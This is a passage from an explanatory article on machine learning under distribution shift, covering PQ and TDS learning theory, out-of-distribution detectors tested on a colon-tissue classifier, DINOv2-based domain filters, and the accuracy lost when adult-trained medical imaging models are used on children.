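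A larger network or more source data would not change this argument. Neither would unlabelled target inputs, since A and B contain the same inputs. The argument resembles the one behind the no free lunch theorems, but here the bad case can easily occur, because a hospital only has to send the model a kind of image it never trained on.

The proof requires that the labels of the new inputs could be anything. Someone with reason to believe that the correct rule is simple, or belongs to a known family, can rule out some of the possibilities. This is why models often work in new settings, and why that success always depends on an assumption about the world that the training data cannot confirm.

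### Learners that refuse single inputs

If no learner can answer every input reliably, we might let learners decline some inputs. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) worked out what such a learner can guarantee in *Beyond Perturbations*. They called the result PQ learning, where P is the source and Q is the target.

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the learner needs unlabelled inputs from the target as well as the option of not classifying an input. Almost any classifier gets some inputs wrong, and the target may consist mostly of those inputs. A spammer who finds one explicit image that gets past a filter can send it thousands of times. Because each copy looks ordinary, the spam is suspicious only when the copies are viewed together. The same can happen without an adversary. For example, a lung-scan classifier trained on scans from before 2019 may miss the abnormalities caused by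 COVID-19, and the new scans may look strange only as a group.

A PQ learner receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It returns a classifier and a selector, which decides whether to accept or reject each input. For any source, any target and any correct rule from a given family, the following two shares must add up to at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ:

- the share of source inputs that the selector rejects
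- the share of target inputs that the selector accepts and the classifier gets wrong

No fixed limit on target rejections is possible, because sometimes the selector should reject every target input, so the definition limits rejections on the source instead. Goldwasser and colleagues give a relative limit: the share of target inputs rejected is at most the share of source inputs rejected plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If the selector rejects 1% of source inputs and the total variation distance is 10%, it can reject at most 11% of target inputs. When the source and target have no inputs in common, the distance is 100% and the limit no longer restricts rejections. A selector could then reject every chest X-ray given to a colon classifier, as it should.

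The definition measures errors as a share of all target inputs, not just the accepted ones. If the error limit ε is 1%, a learner could reject 99% of the target inputs, mislabel all the rest, and still meet the definition. The guarantee also offers little protection against rare inputs that don't belong. One chest X-ray among 10,000 colon slides is about 0.01% of the target, so accepting and mislabeling it would barely add to the error rate.

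In the paper's simplest example, inputs lie on a line, and those between two unknown points are positive while all others are negative. If the training data include some positive examples, the true boundaries must lie in the gaps between the outermost positive examples and the nearest negative ones. The learner declines to classify inputs in those two gaps and makes no errors on the rest.

If every training example is negative, the positive stretch must lie in an unknown gap between training examples. The learner rejects all inputs in any gap that contains more than k target inputs and answers "negative" everywhere else. It makes at most k errors because the positive stretch fits inside a single gap. The learner needs the target inputs to identify the gaps where answering "negative" could cause more than k errors.

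Rejectron, the general algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, first trains an ordinary classifier h on the source data. It then searches the family for another classifier that agrees with h on nearly all source inputs but disagrees with it on many target inputs. The source data give little reason to prefer h to the other classifier, so Rejectron rejects every input on which the two differ. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

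The guarantee is weaker than it would be without a shift. For a family with VC dimension D, the error of ordinary learning shrinks roughly like D/n when some rule in the family is exactly right, while Rejectron's shrinks like √(D/n). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a VC dimension of 10 and 100,000 examples give an error of 0.01% for ordinary learning and 1% for Rejectron. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can improve on the square root in general. They also show that the guarantee weakens if the labels are noisy. If the best rule in the family is wrong up to 1% of the time on both source and target, errors and rejections together may have to be around 10%.

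In a small experiment, a classifier was trained on lower-case handwritten letters and tested on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A version of the algorithm that does not use the training labels was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals. Because this version needs no labels, anyone can add it to an existing classifier if they have the original training inputs and a batch of target inputs. Someone who has downloaded only a trained model starts with neither. Detectors that work from the trained network's outputs avoid this requirement, but they lack the guarantee.

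Goldwasser and colleagues also warn against using PQ learning where rejections would fall mainly on one group of people. Commercial programs that classify gender from photographs have been highly inaccurate for dark-skinned faces, probably because developers trained them mostly on light-skinned ones. A selector that refused dark-skinned faces would reduce the errors but create a different harm. In such cases, the researchers recommend collecting more diverse training data or not using machine learning at all.

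### Learners that refuse a whole test set

Rejectron has a practical drawback. At every step it needs the classifier that best fits a given set of examples, and finding it can take an impractical amount of time even for simple families. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a coarser kind of refusal, TDS learning, in search of faster algorithms. A TDS learner receives the same data as a PQ learner but gives a single verdict on the whole target. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must meet two conditions:

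- Soundness: if it accepts, it returns a classifier whose target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the source and target distributions are identical, it accepts.

One of the algorithms in that paper checks how many target inputs fall where the plausible classifiers disagree. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct rule is "positive above some cut-off". Training finds a cut-off of 0.50, with enough examples to be confident that the true one lies between 0.49 and 0.51. All cut-offs in that band give the same answer for inputs outside it, so the classifier can only be wrong inside it. With ε set at 6%, the algorithm rejects the target if more than 3% of its inputs fall in the band. If the target is the same as the source, only about 2% will, so with enough inputs the algorithm accepts it.

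This learner would also accept a target whose inputs were all close to 1,000, far from anything in the source. If the rule really is a single cut-off near 0.5, every such input is positive, and the learner is right to accept. The learner checks whether the assumed family of rules determines the inputs' labels, not whether the inputs are unfamiliar. If the family is wrong, the guarantee does not hold. Nobody has a family of rules they could trust in this way for colon slides or street photographs.

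*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) later extended TDS learning to neural networks, giving efficient algorithms for networks that predict a number rather than a class. In essence, the algorithm computes a set of features from the source and target samples and accepts only if the features vary together in much the same way in both. The method requires no assumptions about the target inputs, but extreme values must be very rare in the source. For networks with one hidden layer of a common type, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the accuracy required. It grows much faster as layers are added, so the result is far from covering the networks people use for images.

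### The two kinds of refusal turn out to be equivalent

Rejecting a whole test set is no harder than picking out the bad inputs one by one, and it looks easier. Given a PQ learner, one can count the test inputs its selector rejects, reject the whole set if there are too many, and otherwise keep the classifier.

Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved the converse in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*. Any TDS learner that works for every source distribution can be turned into a PQ learner with only a polynomial increase in running time.

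The construction first runs the TDS learner on the source and the target. If the learner accepts, its classifier already has low target error, and the selector can accept everything. If it rejects, it can distinguish a batch of m target inputs from a batch of m source inputs at least some of the time, because it would almost never have rejected a second sample from the source.

The next step turns this into a test for a single input. The proof starts with a batch of m source inputs and replaces them one at a time with target inputs until all of them are from the target. The learner's chance of accepting drops by at least 0.3 percentage points over the m replacements, so at least one replacement lowers it by 0.3/m points or more. If an unknown input takes the place of the one being replaced at that step, and the rest of the batch is held fixed, the learner's verdict is slight evidence of whether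 the unknown input came from the source or the target. With m = 1,000, the guaranteed difference in the chance of accepting is about three in a million.

Standard boosting methods, which combine many weak hints into a strong one, would fail here. They work by reweighting the inputs, and at some point the TDS learner may accept the reweighted target. It then returns a classifier that works for that target but may do badly on the real one, and it gives no new hint to continue with.

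Klivans and colleagues get round this by splitting the space of inputs into regions and running the TDS learner again within each region. If the learner rejects there, they use the new hint to split the region further. The splitting stops in one of three situations:

- The TDS learner accepts within the region. The selector accepts these inputs, and the classifier for that region labels them.
- The region contains almost no source inputs. The selector rejects everything in it, which costs very few rejections on the source.
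- The region contains almost no target inputs. The selector accepts everything in it with an arbitrary label, which causes very few errors on the target.

Over all the regions, the share of source inputs that are rejected and the share of target inputs that are accepted but mislabelled are each at most a constant multiple of ε, as PQ learning requires.

The equivalence also suggests that TDS learning can be hard, because earlier researchers had linked PQ learning to problems that seem very hard. A halfspace, one of the simplest useful classifiers, adds up the inputs with fixed weights and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. Halfspaces are easy to learn when there is no shift or noise. But Klivans and colleagues show that TDS learning of halfspaces to within an error of ε, for arbitrary source distributions, is at least as hard as ordinary learning of rules that require about 1/ε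 halfspace conditions to hold at once. Whether a fast algorithm can learn rules with even two such conditions is a long-standing open question. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can learn rules with many conditions.

TDS learning of conjunctions, which are rules of the form "A and B and C", is as hard as ordinary learning of rules like "A and B, or C and D, or E", another problem that remains unsolved after decades of work. Fast algorithms may still exist, but finding one would solve a famous problem.

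One way around this is to assume a well-behaved source, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues do. Even then, learning can be slow when the labels are noisy. For halfspaces in d dimensions with a Gaussian source (a bell curve in every direction), Stavropoulos proved that a broad class of algorithms needs time that grows like d to a power proportional to 1/ε. This result applies to a stricter version of TDS learning than the usual one for noisy labels, which allows up to three times the error of the best available classifier even when nothing has shifted. Under the usual version, if the best classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the learner may return one that is wrong 15% of the time.

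Another approach, from Klivans and colleagues, lets the learner ask for the label of any input before it sees the target. The learner can then learn halfspaces quickly, whatever the source. It works out the weights from the answers and rejects inputs too close to the threshold to be sure of. But the questions have to be unrestricted, so for colon slides the learner could ask a pathologist to name the tissue in an array of pixels that came from no slide, and there would be no right answer.

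### Harmless shifts and changed rules

TDS learning guarantees acceptance only when the source and target distributions are identical, so a learner can satisfy the definition while rejecting every harmless shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that the original algorithms could reject a target after detecting even a minuscule change. No two hospitals produce identical distributions, so such a learner might never accept data from a new hospital.

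That paper proposes a tolerant version, which must accept whenever the total variation distance between source and target is below some threshold θ. It also shows that a PQ learner can be used to build one, because a selector that rejects few source inputs cannot reject many more from a nearby target. The equivalence result implies that a TDS learner that works for every source can also be made tolerant, but this requires more computation and gives a looser bound on the error.

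However, total variation distance is a poor measure of harm. If a new scanner prints the date in the corner of every image and changes nothing else, a pathologist would hardly notice the difference. But every new image now differs from every old one, so the distance is 100%, and even the tolerant definition permits the learner to reject them all.

The more serious limit is that PQ and TDS learning both assume the correct labelling rule is the same in the source and the target. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this, and give the example of a filter for illegal images, which would be out of date if the law changed. Zhao considers the most common mistake in this area to be naming a type of shift without checking whether the part that is supposed to stay stable does.

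If the labeling rule changes but the inputs do not, a TDS learner must accept, because its completeness condition requires acceptance when the source and target inputs have the same distribution. A classifier with a 1% error under the old rule would have a 99% error under a new rule that reversed every label, and the learner would still satisfy the definition. The change produces a large λ in the Ben-David bound, but detecting it requires target labels. The same problem can arise when a hospital keeps the slides and the model but uses the output for a different decision.

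## Why a classifier does not notice inputs from another domain

Someone who has downloaded a colon classifier and has a single odd image lacks the data that PQ and TDS learners need. They can only look at what the network computes for that image. Many detectors work this way, on the assumption that an image from another domain will produce low confidence or unusual values inside the network.

The sign is often weak, because training gives the network no reason to represent a domain that all its training images share.

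### Confidence far from the training data

In an early result, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a common type, are almost always highly confident about inputs with extreme values. A ReLU is a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

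Suppose we multiply every number in an input by a factor α and keep increasing α. Eventually the input stays in one region, where each score changes at a constant rate. Unless the top two scores grow at the same rate, the gap between them widens without limit and the highest softmax output approaches 1. If the scores are 2α and α, that output is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10.

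This could matter for a flight-delay model if someone entered distances in metres instead of kilometres, making one input a thousand times too large. Images are different because pixel values have a fixed range. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when the inputs are bounded. A street photograph has the same range of pixel values as a tissue slide, so the proof doesn't explain why a colon classifier might be confident about the photograph.

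Hein and colleagues proposed a training method for image classifiers that enforces low confidence on inputs far from the training data. It also searches around those inputs for the points where the classifier is most confident, and enforces low confidence there too. The method lowered confidence far from the data while keeping the error on ordinary test images about the same.

### Why training discards the domain

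Yang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on extreme values. They call it domain feature collapse, and they state it in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

H(A) is the entropy of A, the average number of bits needed to state its value, and H(A | B) is the average number still needed once B is known. With nine equally common tissues, the label has an entropy of 3.17 bits. A variable that determines the tissue has 3.17 bits of mutual information with the label, and a variable unrelated to the tissue has none.

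The theorem splits an image x into two independent parts. The class features, x_y, determine the label y. The domain features, x_d, show what kind of image it is. The network turns the image into a representation z, the list of numbers (or features) from which it calculates its class scores. Yang and colleagues assume that training finds a z that keeps everything relevant to the label and minimises

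L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

The first term penalizes information about the image, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets their relative weight. Under these assumptions, I(x_d; z) = 0, so the representation contains no information about the domain features.

The proof covers only representations that keep all the relevant information. These have the same I(z; y), and therefore the same reward, so they differ only in their penalty. Because the network computes z from x without randomness, the penalty equals H(z). For nine equally common tissues, the minimum penalty is 3.17 bits, just enough to give the label. Adding one evenly split yes-or-no fact about the staining, unrelated to the tissue, would raise the penalty to 4.17 bits without increasing the reward. Dropping part of the label to make room for that fact would break the assumption that z keeps everything relevant.

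A less technical example in the paper is Barney, a purple cartoon dinosaur. A model that learned to recognise dinosaurs by their shape might classify Barney as a dinosaur, because colour never helped it tell the training classes apart.

The theorem applies to datasets with a single domain. ImageNet, by contrast, includes animals, vehicles and buildings, so features that reveal the kind of image also help choose the label. Researchers have mostly tested detectors on classifiers trained on such varied collections, which may be why the problem received little attention.

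The assumptions are strong, however. Ordinary training minimises classification error and does not directly penalise every bit in the representation. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice, although they describe the collapse as inevitable. The theorem also concerns the training distribution. A network could disregard small staining differences between colon slides and still produce very different features for a chest X-ray, a type of image that was not in its training data.

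### Foreign images given to the colon classifier

Yang and colleagues used eleven image collections, each from a single domain, such as colon tissue, food, rocks or kidney tissue. For each collection, they withheld about a third of the classes to serve as in-domain unseen classes, trained on the rest, and repeated this with five random choices of classes. The foreign images came from eight other collections, including handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers, textures, everyday photographs and chest X-rays.

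The main classifier was ResNet-50, a standard vision network already trained on ImageNet, which they trained further on each dataset. They then applied several detectors to the same trained network:

- Softmax confidence uses the highest softmax figure and treats a low one as a sign of an unfamiliar input.
- ReAct limits unusually large values inside the network before it calculates the scores.
- Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest class, allowing for how much the features normally vary.
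- The nearest-neighbour method measures the distance to nearby training images in the space of features.

The usual measure of a detector is FPR@95, the share of foreign inputs it wrongly accepts when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, a follow-up by the same group, instead defines FPR@95 as the share of familiar inputs the detector wrongly rejects when set to catch 95% of foreign ones. Yang and colleagues appear to use this second definition too, because the false positives they discuss are rejected in-domain images. Under either definition, 0% is perfect and random guessing gives 95%.

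These are the FPR@95 figures, in per cent, for the colon classifier:

| Detector | Chest X-rays | Digits | Textures | Average of eight foreign sets | Unseen tissue classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 3.3 | 38.2 | 96.1 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| ReAct | 41.0 | 45.7 | 74.2 | 61.2 | 39.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 12.4 | 26.7 | 17.8 | 13.2 | 40.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 16.7 | 27.7 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 40.8 |

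Under the reversed definition, a laboratory using softmax confidence to catch 95% of the foreign images would also reject 53% of its own colon patches. The paper's abstract gives 53% as the figure for digits, but the detailed results show 38.2% for digits and 53.0% for the average.

Performance varied widely around the average. Softmax confidence detected chest X-rays well but was no better than guessing on textures. On the X-rays, this simpler detector had a rate of only 3.3%, compared with 41.0% for ReAct. Yang and colleagues cite the ReAct figure to argue that even a nearby medical domain causes trouble, which is true of ReAct but not of softmax confidence.

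Results also varied by dataset. Softmax confidence scored 15.4% for the butterfly classifier and 76.6% for the kidney classifier. For the satellite classifier, foreign images such as digits and street scenes were harder to detect (49.8%) than unseen types of land use (41.3%), although a person would find the foreign images much easier to reject. Over ten datasets, leaving out rocks, softmax confidence averaged 38.9% and ReAct averaged 47.7%.

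### How much information about the domain survives

A poor detector doesn't prove that the network has lost all information about the domain. Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to relate the two. For an even mixture of familiar and foreign images, it says that

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I

where e is the error rate in telling the two kinds apart, I is the information in the features about which kind an image is, and H_b(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. If the features contain 0.1 bits of this information, no detector can have an error rate below about 32%. With 0.5 bits, the limit is about 11%.

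A detector with few errors therefore proves that the information is present, but many errors do not prove that it is absent, because the detector may be using the information badly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their experiments do not directly measure I(x_d; z) or prove that it is zero.

Their own results show that the colon classifier's features retain some information about the domain. Mahalanobis distance had an FPR@95 of 12.5%, against 53.0% for softmax confidence on the same trained network, and averaged 16.2% over ten datasets. Much of the domain information evidently survived, even though it had little effect on softmax confidence.

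The formula for Mahalanobis distance suggests how it can recover this information:

distance to class c = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the features for class c, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary in each direction. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A difference of one unit adds 1²/2² = 0.25 to the distance in the first direction but 1²/0.1² = 100 in the second. A foreign image may therefore stand out even if it differs only slightly, provided the difference is in a direction where colon slides hardly vary.

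Software often adds a small constant to the variances to keep the calculation stable, which also limits this magnification. If the constant is 0.1, the contribution falls from 100 to about 9.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* measured how concentrated the features are. ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, but the variation in the colon features was spread over only about five directions (an effective rank of 5.2). With six training classes, the class averages can differ in at most five independent directions. Only 0.9% of the variance was between patches of the same class. This is close to the collapse that the theorem predicts.

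On the six most collapsed datasets, the features of foreign images nevertheless had more energy outside the main directions than those of familiar images in 28 of 30 trained networks. The follow-up paper proves that distance-based detectors fail if both kinds of images have very little energy outside the main directions, but real networks meet that condition only approximately.

The degree of collapse also does not reliably predict how well a detector works. Rock photographs were the least collapsed dataset, with an effective rank of about 308, yet the Mahalanobis detector of Yang and colleagues had an FPR@95 of 44.2% on them. The rock collection is small and varied, so other causes may have contributed. Performance also depends on the choice of training classes. In the follow-up, the colon result for Mahalanobis distance averaged 12.7%, with a spread of 14.2 points over the five splits.

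The starting network matters too. Yang and colleagues also used DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on a very broad collection of images. After they trained it further on colon patches, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that single-domain training inevitably destroys the information. The same combination did much worse on food (37.3%) and yoga poses (49.1%), so it isn't a general solution.

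### Unusual features and uncertain labels

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that better formulas cannot fully solve the detection problem. Methods based on features measure whether the network's features are unusual, and methods based on class scores measure whether the label is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution.

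In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of test images correctly. When it was shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with the cat features, because nothing in training had required the network to tell cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Dogs are a new class from the same domain, so the example doesn't show that a completely different kind of image would be equally hard to detect.

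Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to find out whether the fault lay in the features or the detector. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on features from images labelled as familiar or foreign. An ordinary detector never has those foreign examples. They ran the test with four networks trained on ImageNet and with several foreign collections, including ImageNet-OOD, which shows classes missing from ImageNet.

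Even the oracle could not cleanly separate the hardest collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, and found that it still exceeded 5% for the largest version of DINOv2. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, since their oracle draws only a straight boundary and a more flexible classifier might find further differences. Ordinary detectors did even worse than the oracle, so they failed to use some of the information in the features.

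One reason is that most features are unrelated to the difference between the classifier's domain and another. Using the foreign images to choose the most useful directions improved Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign collection made the detector worse on others, so someone who doesn't know what kind of foreign input to expect cannot choose the directions in advance.

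Uncertain labels cause a different error. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate. Detectors based on class scores barely distinguished these images from ImageNet-OOD, with an AUROC of about 0.6. They also performed close to chance on pictures of stripes, because the network was as confident about stripes as about its own classes.

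#### Proposed remedies

Showing the network some foreign images during training may not be enough. Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a collection of outliers, which improved detection on most of the tests with new classes, but not on handwritten digits. The network's accuracy on altered versions of images it should have recognised also fell by more than ten points. A hospital's classifier trained this way could reject more foreign images but be less accurate on images from a new scanner.

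Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limit. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Another common remedy is an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose answers are combined. *What Classifiers Know What They Don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compares eight training algorithms and six measures of uncertainty. The classifiers were trained on 266 ImageNet classes and tested on those and 266 others. Ensembles of ordinary classifiers did best, along with MIMO, a method that trains one network to classify several images at once.

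Li and colleagues object that disagreement between plausible models is the wrong quantity to measure. Plausible models agree more as the training data grow, but inputs from another domain remain just as foreign. In their test of a related method, detection got worse as they added training data. Ensembles may still have been the best option in the earlier comparison, because the other methods were also imperfect.

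A model that estimates how probable each input is under the training distribution seems closer to what we want, but whether an input is foreign also depends on how probable it is under the foreign distribution. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs assigns lower probability to inputs further from 0 in either direction, and flagging low-probability inputs as foreign gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, assigns lower probability to larger numbers and reaches 0.92. It does better only because the foreign inputs happen to lie to the right.

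#### A reply from 2026

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap between the information available and what detectors pick up. A linear classifier given labelled foreign examples separated familiar from foreign inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00 in 19 settings covering images, documents and text. Detectors fitted only to familiar data usually did worse.

The gap varied greatly. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, the best detector was within 0.001 of the labelled classifier at recognising pictures of house numbers. The largest gap, 0.287, was for newsgroup messages about Mac hardware, a topic withheld from a text classifier's training. So even if detectors measure the wrong thing, as the objection holds, they can still succeed on inputs very unlike the training data. But CIFAR-10 is a varied collection,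 so its near-zero gap is little evidence of what would happen with a classifier trained only on colon slides.

Balachandran had earlier reported that the gap grows as foreign inputs become more like familiar ones, but withdrew the claim because the similarity measure was itself a detection score, which made the argument circular. With an independent measure, the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

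The same paper shows how a faulty test can make a detector look worse than it is. The test used memos as unfamiliar documents, but memos were one of the document classifier's training classes, and the detector had used them as examples of familiar documents. The detector scored an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

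### Filtering by domain before classification

If the classifier's own features contain too little information about the domain, we can use features from another network. Yang and colleagues put a domain filter in front of the classifier, using DINOv2 without any further training. The filter works as follows:

1. Run every training image through DINOv2 and store its features.
2. For each stored image, measure the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour among the training images. Set a threshold that 99% of these distances fall below.
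3. Measure the same kind of distance for a new image, and reject the image if it exceeds the threshold.
4. Pass the remaining images to an ordinary detector, such as ReAct, that uses the trained classifier's features to look for unseen classes.

For the colon classifier, adding the filter reduced ReAct's FPR@95 on foreign images from 61.2% to 0.7%. On the reversed definition, FPR@95 is the share of genuine images wrongly rejected when 95% of foreign images are caught. A laboratory with 10,000 genuine colon patches would then wrongly reject about 5,300 of them with softmax confidence, 1,250 with Mahalanobis distance and 70 with the filter followed by ReAct.

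DINOv2 may have seen many images like those in the foreign collections, which could make the test too easy. Yang and colleagues therefore included chest X-rays, treating both X-rays and colon slides as domains DINOv2 had not seen. Pretrained features alone had an FPR@95 of 0.1% on that pair.

The gain depended on the second detector. Over ten datasets, the filter reduced the figure for the nearest-neighbour method from 25.8% to 2.5%, but the figure for Mahalanobis distance only from 16.2% to 11.8%. This is odd, since the same filter should have rejected the same images in both cases.

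#### What the filter costs

The threshold rejects some good images by design. If 1% of the training images lie beyond it, it should reject about 1% of new images from the same distribution, however well the second detector works. A looser threshold would reject fewer good images but might accept more images from other domains. When Yang and colleagues set it to include 99.9% of the training images, the average FPR@95 for the filter with nearest neighbours rose from 2.5% to 7.7%.

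Unusual training images can cause the same problem. The rock collection contains close-ups of minerals, rock formations outdoors and a kitchen with a marble countertop. Because the images vary so much, the threshold had to be loose, at about 1.78, compared with 0.47 for colon tissue. The nearest-neighbour filter had an FPR@95 of 52.5%. Tightening the threshold to include only 98% of the training images reduced this to 27.9%, but doubled the expected share of good images rejected, from 1% to 2%. Before adjusting the threshold, a developer could check whether images like the kitchen belong in the training set.

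The filter can't help much with unseen classes from the same domain. A patch of an unlisted tissue is still a tissue slide, so it should pass the filter, which leaves the second detector to catch it. The second detector does this badly. Pretrained features alone had an average FPR@95 of 79.7% on unseen classes. The nearest-neighbour method scored 64.3% with the filter, almost the same as the 64.4% it scored without the filter.

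The user must also run a second network on every image and needs the original training images, or at least their stored features, to set up the filter.

#### Teaching the classifier about the domain

*Beyond the Class Subspace* tries to avoid the second network by using DINOv2 only during training. Its method, Teacher-Guided Training, first removes from the DINOv2 features the directions that separate the class averages. The classifier then has two tasks. It must choose the right label, and an extra layer must predict the remaining DINOv2 features from the classifier's own. The combined loss is

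L = classification loss + λ × (1 − cosine similarity)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the predicted and actual features point in the same direction, and λ sets how much this second task counts. To predict features that don't separate the classes, the network has to keep information that ordinary training would tend to discard. After training, the developer removes the extra layer and DINOv2, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

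Over eight datasets, this reduced the FPR@95 on foreign images from 25.6% to 13.9% for Mahalanobis distance and from 51.3% to 42.2% for softmax confidence. Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2 features alone reached 1.1%, so the classifier acquired only part of DINOv2's ability to recognise foreign images. The method also requires retraining, so someone who has only a finished model cannot use it.

Most classifiers kept or improved their accuracy on the original task, but the yoga classifier lost about four percentage points. The error rate for detecting unseen classes with Mahalanobis distance also fell, from 70.1% to 59.1%. That is still high, and the paper calls this kind of detection "largely unsolved" for single-domain classifiers.

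#### Unfamiliar inputs that the model gets right

A domain filter assumes that a model should not answer an unfamiliar input. This makes sense for a chest X-ray given to a colon classifier, but a model can also be right about an input that looks unusual. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in language models that choose an answer from a fixed list, such as the purpose of a customer's message. Distance from familiar data predicted errors for some changes in the data but not for others. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions that resembled the familiar data.

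They therefore predicted the risk of error from other signs, mainly the model's uncertainty. The system gave no answer when the predicted risk exceeded a threshold, and distance only determined how strict that threshold was. If an input resembled a known setting, the system used a threshold tested on labelled examples from that setting. Otherwise it used a stricter one.

The aim was to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. A learned uncertainty score with a tested threshold missed this target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests on changed data, depending on the model. The highest option probability, with a threshold tested the same way, missed it in 5 to 15. Using distance to choose the threshold made little further difference. Saeed and colleagues can guarantee the error rate only when new inputs follow the same distribution as the examples used to test the threshold, and they state that no guarantee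 is possible for unseen shifts.

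## How much accuracy is lost in a new population or setting

A model trained on adult chest X-rays may misread a baby's, even though the image would pass any filter that checks for chest X-rays and most of the possible findings are the same. When researchers use a model unchanged on new patients or at a new hospital, the results range from almost no loss of accuracy to near-total failure. The model's score on its original test does not reliably predict how much accuracy it will lose.

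### Adult-trained models used on children

The largest body of evidence concerns medical images. Makers label few imaging models for use in children, so doctors may use models trained on adults instead. In *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, Laborie, Lee and colleagues (2026) found 20 studies that had tested unmodified adult models on children. The studies covered 16 groups of between 30 and 7,357 children, and all but two studies reported a loss in performance. The models performed worst on children aged two or under.

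The biggest losses were in finding lung nodules, small round spots that may be cancer. Sensitivity, the share of real cases that a model finds, was 68–100% in adults and 26–68% in children. The comparison is loose because the adult range comes from earlier literature rather than from tests of the same systems. The nodule studies included no children under four, so the finding about the youngest children comes from other tasks.

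Many of those tasks involve outlining an organ. Researchers score an outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 0.80. The table gives results that Laborie and colleagues collected, with AUROCs for pneumonia and Dice scores for the rest.

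| Task and age of the children | Adult model on adults | Adult model on children | Model trained on or adapted to children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs on X-rays, under 2 | 0.954 | 0.368 | 0.86 |
| Lungs on X-rays, 11 to 17 | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.945 |
| Organs on CT scans, 0 to 2 | 0.80–0.92 | 0.07–0.65 | 0.78–0.97 (all ages) |
| Whole brain on MRI, 2 to 4 | 0.715 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays, 1 to 5 | 0.7–1.0 | 0.74 | 0.91–0.99 |

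The adult brain model scored higher on children than on adults, although training on children's scans improved it further. So a model can score higher in a new population than in its original one and still be poorly suited to the new one.

The review's two exceptions were a program that outlines organs in the head and neck and one that classifies thyroid nodules. The thyroid program had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 in children, about the same as in adults. The patient's position affected the head-and-neck program more than age did. It did equally well in adults and children who lay in the standard position, but some of its scores fell to between 0 and 0.1 in both groups when patients lay face down or rotated.

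### Harder cases or unfamiliar ones

On the children's pneumonia X-rays, the model trained on adults had an AUROC of 0.74, while models trained on children reached 0.91 to 0.99 on the same collection. The images evidently contained enough information to identify pneumonia more accurately, so the adult model's lower score was not simply due to children's X-rays being harder to read. Some of the gap may be unrelated to age, though, because the child-trained models had also learned from X-rays taken at the same hospital.

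The review *Pediatric pulmonary nodules* found no lung nodule detector trained on children, so detectors trained on adults cannot yet be compared with ones trained on children. The review gives good reasons to think that detecting nodules is harder in children. Hardie and colleagues found that the average nodule measured 5.4 mm in children and 11 mm in adults. Salman and colleagues tested a commercial detector on 30 patients aged 12 to 18, and it found 39% of their nodules. It found 68% when they excluded nodules smaller than the software was designed to detect. Murphy, in *AI primed for pulmonary nodule detection in adults*, gives the minimum sizes as 3 mm for solid nodules and 5 mm for fainter ones.

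Small nodules account for much of the shortfall in that study. But a tiny nodule in a child with cancer may be a metastasis, and finding it could change the treatment. Leaving such nodules out of the test improves the detector's results but doesn't make it more useful to these patients.

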